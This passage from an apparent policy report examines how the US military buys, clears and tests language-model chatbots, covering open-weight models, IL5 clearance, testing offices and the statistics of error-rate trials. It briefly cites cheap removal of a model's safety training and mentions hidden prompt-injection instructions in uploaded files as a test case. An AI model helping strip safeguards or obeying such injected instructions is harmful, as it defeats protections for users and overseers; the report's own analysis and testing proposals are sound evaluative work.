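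Users can also remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. That cost is negligible for a military that wants a model to discuss weapons.

Chinese military buyers have since turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows any use. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. A tender shows what a buyer wants, but the system may never have worked or been delivered. In *Artificial Eyes* (2025), the American security company Recorded Future examined patents and procurement records and concluded that the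 Chinese military had probably adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work.

Some of the published claims warrant caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-based planning system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. That is about five thousandths of a second per scenario, too short for a language model to write even a sentence about each one in turn. The model may have set up the problem for faster software. The human figure is just as odd, because no staff plans a battle by spending 17 seconds on each of 10,000 scenarios.

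A more ordinary case shows how little control a developer keeps over a model once others can download it. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military hospital had installed a version of DeepSeek called R1-70B to suggest treatment plans to doctors. DeepSeek made the only R1 model of that size by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's answers. The hospital was therefore probably running a retrained American model whose licence still prohibited military use.

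Critics of Anthropic can fairly question the benefit of American companies restricting their own country's armed forces while China's face no such limits. This is a serious argument about weapons, and one company's contract could not have worked as arms control. The argument is much weaker for surveillance, because that limit was meant to protect Americans from their own government, and they need that protection just as much whether or not China can use DeepSeek.

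### Depending on one supplier

When Trump announced the ban, Claude was reportedly the only large model in use on the Pentagon's classified systems. Michael later admitted that relying so heavily on one supplier had been a mistake. The Pentagon kept using Claude in Iran after calling it an unacceptable threat. Anthropic's lawyers presented this as a contradiction, and it partly is, but a department that feared only future updates could reasonably keep the version it had already tested while it looked for a replacement.

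By August, officials told the Times that they had replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that had used it, including Maven. They did not say how well the replacements performed.

When an office replaces one model with another, it must adjust and recheck the tools it built around the first. Suppose an intelligence office has to switch during a war and has 60 saved prompts and agents built around Claude, including a prompt to keep every "possibly" from the original reports. A different model may follow that instruction less reliably, or need it worded differently. If each tool takes two days to adjust and check against old reports, the switch adds 120 working days. Analysts must also learn how the new model behaves. Someone who knew that Claude tended to confuse two similar unit names won't know which names its replacement confuses.

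Contractors had a harder time because the instructions kept changing. In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest suppliers to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to stand by and warned that the guidance could change again with the court cases. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic entirely. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on any single language model.

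The government also made an exception for itself to the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. In April, after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency used it "on an experimental basis" to test American networks and look for holes in foreign ones. A recently departed official told the Times that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

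GenAI.mil now offers models from three companies, and an official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid being locked into one vendor. Having several vendors protects the department if one company withdraws or falls out with the Secretary. It doesn't help if all three companies' models make the same mistake about a ship's cargo, and it helps only a little if every saved prompt was written for one of them. An open-weight model on the military's own computers would be a useful reserve, since nobody could take it away. The military would have to maintain it, and it would usually be weaker than the best commercial models, but it could handle fuel requests and translations while staff tested a replacement.

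## How military chatbots are tested before and after purchase

When the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026, officials had to decide which other models were fit for the same work. Most of the approvals they could rely on concern security, and a model can receive all of them before anyone has measured how often its summaries are wrong.

### From contract to desktop

Take the supply clerk who needs 18 oil filters and gets a request for 30, because the model counted the same trucks twice. A commercial model goes through roughly these checks before and after it reaches that clerk:

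| Step | Who does it | What they check | Would it catch the wrong number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The supplier | General ability and safety | Only if the tests include a similar task |
| Contract | Pentagon buyers | Price, terms of use, objectivity | No |
| Cloud clearance | Defense Information Systems Agency | Security of the hosting and the data | No |
| Authority to operate | The official responsible for the network | Remaining security risks | No |
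| Local test | The office that will use the tool | Whether it works as expected | Yes, if the test includes parts requests |
| Daily use | The clerk and a supervisor | Each document | Yes, if one of them reads the maintenance reports |

Objectivity is on the list because of the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) notes that the strategy made objectivity a primary criterion for buying a model. The strategy mainly addresses ideological slant, but a model without slant can still make factual errors, such as counting the same truck twice.

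The local test is the first time the military itself checks the answers. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) tells offices to test tools in a controlled environment and to allow for the same prompt producing different outputs. This advice is sensible but sets no pass mark. It also works better for a tool that one office buys for one job than for a portal that opened to three million people at once, where nobody in particular is responsible for testing parts requests.

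### What an IL5 clearance covers

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an impact level (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL2 covers public information, and IL4 covers controlled unclassified information. IL5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including data on national security systems, and IL6 covers secret material.

Assessors start from FedRAMP, the federal government's common security standard for cloud services, and add military requirements. They examine how the service encrypts data, who can log in, what the logs record and how quickly the company repairs security flaws. They also check who can administer the servers and whether the service keeps military data separate from commercial customers' data. Defense One reported that ChatGPT went through "months of security testing" before it was added to GenAI.mil.

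The clearance does not measure accuracy on military tasks, so a model that gives poor answers can still be cleared. It also gives limited protection against prompt injection, because the hidden instruction arrives in a file that an authorised user has uploaded through the proper channel.

The clearance is still worth having because it makes a planner's uploads much less likely to end up on a poorly protected commercial server. But users may wrongly assume that a chatbot approved for sensitive data is also approved for important work.

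### What Task Force Lima found

The Pentagon knew early on that it lacked good ways to test language models. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary created Task Force Lima within the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to study generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* lists hallucinations, security weaknesses, the difficulty of explaining outputs, and "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems that should restrict how the department uses the technology. It says leaders should deploy the tools only for suitable tasks.

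The task force also found that the Pentagon's buying process was designed for hardware. Testing of a language model has to continue after the purchase because the supplier may replace the model within months, whereas a tank will be much the same five years after it passes its trials. The task force recommended placing testers inside pilot projects and learning the tools' limits before rolling the tools out to the whole department.

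The CDAO had more ambitious plans for measurement. Breaking Defense (2024) reported in *Useful or dangerous* that the CDAO would publish a maturity model by the end of June 2024, with five levels for how accurate and complete a language model's output is without human help, along with datasets for comparing models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the CDAO had hired Scale AI to build test sets for support work, such as organising the findings of after-action reports. These were the right things to build, because a clerk's office could have looked up a model's level for its own kind of task. But the task force's closing summary doesn't mention the maturity model.

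A Pentagon-funded project showed why progress was slow. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes software for testing AI systems, with language models as one of two trial cases. The researchers concluded that the approach could speed up test development, but still needed work on metrics, datasets and ways to balance results when one system does several tasks with competing goals. A summary tool has competing goals, for example, because a shorter summary is quicker to read but more likely to omit a qualifier such as "possibly".

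By December 2024 the Defense Department had decided it knew enough to start adopting the technology widely, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024). The CDAO closed the task force and divided its work among other offices. GenAI.mil opened a year later. NIPRGPT served as a large pilot in the meantime, but its public figures show how many people used it, not how many mistakes it made.

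### Which guidance still applies

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), which deserves to be better known, divides testing into four kinds. Testers examine the model by itself, then the whole system around it, then how well the system helps people understand a situation and make decisions, and finally how it performs in realistic missions against realistic adversaries. Most published scores for language models cover only the first kind.

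The CDAO issued a memo of guidelines and guardrails for generative AI, followed by a toolkit for applying them. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced 33 additional tools and a screening guide to help project leaders decide whether generative AI suits the job. The toolkit is a technical resource that helps teams test carefully, but it doesn't prevent them from skipping the tests.

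The table shows what has become of the main rules and guidance.

| Rule or guidance | What it adds for a chat tool | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IL5 | Security requirements for the cloud service | In use |
| Task Force Lima's findings | Advice on suitable uses and on testing during pilots | Task force closed in 2024; summary still online in June |
| CDAO's testing frameworks | Four kinds of test, as guidance | Still online in July |
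| Generative AI toolkit | Questions and tools for project leaders | Still online in June |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | Limits and minimum checks for risky uses | Revoked on 5 June |

Guidance on the CDAO website may not be followed in practice. The January strategy also directed the office to align existing AI guidance with the strategy's priorities, above all speed, so the older guidance may now carry less weight.

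President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The accompanying framework prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless it clearly warned readers of this. For high-impact uses, it also required tests in realistic conditions and a review by people outside the development team. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance.

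The rule on warnings was probably still in force when an analyst wrote the false report about the Chinese ship. If so, the rule didn't prevent that mistake, and its later revocation can't explain it. But revoking the rule was strange, because complying with it takes one line of text.

Trump's memorandum calls for "rigorous" measures, including testing and evaluation. It gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods. White House advisers would review the methods before any publication, and some may remain classified. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

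Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration's June directives as a move towards caution. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). On testing, EPIC has the better case for now, because the old framework named particular uses and set minimum checks for them, whereas the new memorandum mostly orders officials to write testing methods. Klare could still be right if those methods are strict and mandatory.

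### The weapons directive and what it leaves out

The Pentagon's toughest AI rules are in Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before they enter service. The directive also requires realistic testing of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has chosen.

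A chat tool that summarises reports is not a weapon under this definition. Suppose a commander approves a guided missile attack on the fuel depot in the earlier port example, partly because of the model's sentence about military trucks. The missile's seeker will have gone through years of trials, but the model may not have been tested at all. The directive would not require it to be, because a person selected the target.

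Target validation still applies, and a good board may catch the mistake. But validation examines one file at a time, so the board would need a test to learn that the tool drops qualifiers from one summary in fifty.

Trump's memorandum ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Extending the weapons review to every chat tool would be a mistake, because it would waste senior officials' time on approving software for routine tasks such as leave forms. A narrower rule would require a test whenever an office plans to use a model's output as evidence about a target, regardless of why the software was bought.

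Congress has taken small steps in this direction. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires regular reports on autonomous weapons, but again not on chat tools. The act for 2026 is more useful because it orders the Pentagon to set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models and to develop a common framework for assessing them by June 2027, about a year and a half after GenAI.mil launched.

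### Fewer people to run the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. The armed services have their own testers but also want their programmes to succeed. "You need to have DOT&E to tell you that you tested right," former Pentagon acquisition chief Bill LaPlante said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

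In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. The office was back to 45 posts by September.

The starting figure is uncertain because the unit totals in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89 posts in May 2025. Depending on which figure is right, the office has lost about half or nearly two-thirds of its civilian posts. Its list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO found several factors contributed to this. Even so, there are now almost four programmes per post, up from two or three before the cuts. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise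 for some programmes.

The loss of senior posts may matter as much as the number of staff lost. In a letter quoting GAO's findings, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that senior civilians had put the testing office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. A junior tester may find it harder to tell a general that a system isn't ready.

These cuts to DOT&E weakened a plan for better tests of generative AI. When Task Force Lima closed, it named DOT&E as the CDAO's partner in finding new ways to test the technology, and Hegseth ordered the cuts five months later. GenAI.mil would not have faced a DOT&E test even without the cuts, because the office works mainly on weapons.

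#### Three people in ten posts

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, but it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

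GAO explains that the CDAO writes the guidance and the armed services and agencies carry it out, so three people were never expected to test the department's AI themselves. The staff shortage is most damaging when the services and agencies need help. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the council where these organisations were meant to share solutions didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because officials were busy with the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four organisations said that working together could have eased problems they had in that period.

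GAO also asked ten defence organisations about one AI system each. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. Four said their offices had identified no operational risks. The ten systems included automatic target recognition and agents, so the answers can't show how well the department monitors chatbots. But an ordinary office tool probably gets less attention than these systems, each of which someone chose to report on.

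Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two other answers from the survey. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and design. The first problem should be easy to fix, and it is becoming urgent as the Pentagon moves commercial models onto its secret networks. The second is harder, but a buyer can still learn a lot about a model by giving it tasks and checking its answers.

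The CDAO knew of 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. It can't have been counting agents individually, because staff have built hundreds of thousands of them. The department accepted by email GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

### Britain's broader rule

JSP 936, Britain's main rulebook on military AI, covers dependable AI across defence, so it applies to a ministry chatbot even though the chatbot isn't a weapon. Teams must consider a project's ethical risks and show that the system is reliable enough for its intended use. Riskier projects need more senior approval.

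Each major part of the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how that part applies these rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reviews the first results of this arrangement, which the ministry describes as being at an early stage. An ethics panel with members from academia, industry and civil society had met ten times when the review was published.

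The British rules are a better starting point than the American split between weapons and everything else. If an intelligence officer starts using a drafting tool to describe possible targets, the British rules already cover the tool, but its earlier assessment may not fit the new job, and someone has to notice the change. The ministry has no central record of where its staff use AI in policy papers. If its records are no better elsewhere, a tool could easily end up doing work it was never assessed for. Naming a responsible senior officer also does not show how often Chat-MoD is wrong.

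### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers want to show that a summary tool makes a serious error in fewer than one summary in 1,000. Running it on 100 sets of reports and finding no errors would not be enough, because a tool with a 2% error rate would get the same result about 13% of the time.

The general calculation is short. If each trial has the same probability p of an error, and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is:

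(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot makes no mistakes on a random sample of the prompts it would face in use, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about three divided by the number of prompts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a mistake. If the chatbot makes one mistake, the test needs about 4,700 prompts to support the same bound.

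| Error rate the testers want to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

A good tool can fail such a test. If its true error rate is one in 3,000, a third of the target rate, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. Testers should therefore decide before they begin how many trials they will run and how many errors they will accept. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep testing until the results look good.

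#### When 3,000 trials are really 100

The trials must also be independent. Asking 30 questions about each of 100 reports produces 3,000 answers, but one badly scanned report could spoil all 30 answers about it. In the worst case, the testers learn only as much as they would from 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.1%.

The results also do not apply to material that differs from the test material. Trump's memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 0.05% of summaries of tidy reports, but in 2% when the reports are garbled. If 1% of the test material is garbled, the overall error rate is 0.07%, which is below one in 1,000. In a war, 20% of the material might be garbled, and the same tool's error rate would be 0.44%, about six times as high.

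Changing the task has the same effect. A model's good record on maintenance reports is weak evidence that it will handle intercepts well, because the writers of intercepted messages may be lying and the important word may be a code name.

Updating the model also weakens the evidence, because the old trials tested only the old version. A new version may well be better on average, but it can lose a behavior that mattered, such as keeping every "possibly" when summarizing. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and one version of Gemini was in use within four days. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check each summary, 3,000 trials take 1,500 hours. Twenty reviewers could finish in about two working weeks, which meets the 30-day target but is longer than the four days Gemini took.

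Checking after deployment can add evidence more cheaply. If an office compares 60 randomly chosen summaries a week with their sources and finds no serious errors, it will have 3,000 clean checks in 50 weeks. But if the supplier replaces the model every month, the office gets only about 260 checks per version, enough to put an upper bound of a little over 1% on the serious error rate.

### A test for an intelligence summary tool

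No military appears to have published a full test of a language model that summarises intelligence. The CDAO's four kinds of test are a good basis for one.

Testers could begin with the model alone. They would collect 3,000 packets of old reports, each about as much as an analyst reads in a night, and have specialists list the facts and doubts that a good summary must keep. The packets should be new to the model, since its summaries may otherwise reflect how events turned out. A serious error would be one that could change a reader's decision, such as a false claim, a missing warning or a rumour presented as fact.

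People can't check every sentence, so software would check the outputs first. The Mack Institute at the Wharton business school points to a method called human-calibrated automated testing. Specialists grade a sample of outputs, software grades all of them, and testers use the specialists' grades to correct the software's scores. Specialists would still read every summary the software flagged, plus some that it passed, because the grading software may have the same weaknesses as the model.

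Next, testers would examine the full system, including the search over classified files. They would plant an outdated version of a report, references to two units with nearly identical names, and a document with a hidden instruction. They would also leave the answer out of some packets to see whether the tool indicates that it is missing.

The third test, which testers are most likely to skip, measures people's performance with the tool. Suppose one group of analysts works unaided and makes a serious error in 4% of summaries, while another group uses the tool under the same time limit and makes one in 2%. Testers would need about 1,140 summaries from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sixty analysts per group, each summarizing 20 packets, would produce 1,200 summaries, which is just enough, or slightly too few if some analysts are much more careful than others.

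In a separate round, testers would plant 100 errors in the tool's drafts and count how many the analysts catch. If they catch 80, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Most of the planted errors should come after dozens of sound drafts, when people stop opening the sources. Testers should also give the finished summaries to some of the officers who have to decide what to do next, and the original reports to others. If the two groups make different choices, the summaries have lost something important.

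The last test would be an exercise with night shifts, slow networks and an opposing team that feeds in false reports. An adversary that knows a headquarters relies on summaries will try to write reports that the chatbot summarises badly.

This programme would take several thousand hours of skilled work, which is a small amount for a tool whose output may help to justify an attack or a boarding.

### When light testing is enough

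A 3,000-trial test would be wasteful for a tool that drafts award citations. If staff write 10,000 citations with a model, 1% contain an error and each error takes ten minutes to fix, the corrections will take about 17 hours, compared with 1,500 hours for the test's reviewers. A manager could instead try the tool on 50 old citations, correct whatever looks wrong and start using it, since a soldier receiving an award will probably notice a misspelled name.

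Delaying a new model for testing also has drawbacks. If the new model makes errors in 1% of documents and the old one in 2%, an office that produces 100,000 documents a month will have 3,000 more documents with errors during a three-month test. Staff who get tired of waiting may also go back to commercial chatbots on their phones. Task Force Lima was worried about this, and recommended secure experimental tools and guidance on low-risk experiments. The Pentagon was right to want people to try the technology on dull work.

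Light testing is reasonable when a mistake does little harm and is easy to see and reverse. This is usually true of press releases and awards. It isn't true of maintenance instructions, even though they aren't used for targeting, because a wrong torque setting can bring down a helicopter. Light testing is also enough for a background summary of a port while people use it only to plan relief supplies. If an analyst wants to add the summary to a target file, someone should first check it against the original reports. Labeling the summary as the output of a lightly tested tool would let the analyst know that this check is needed.
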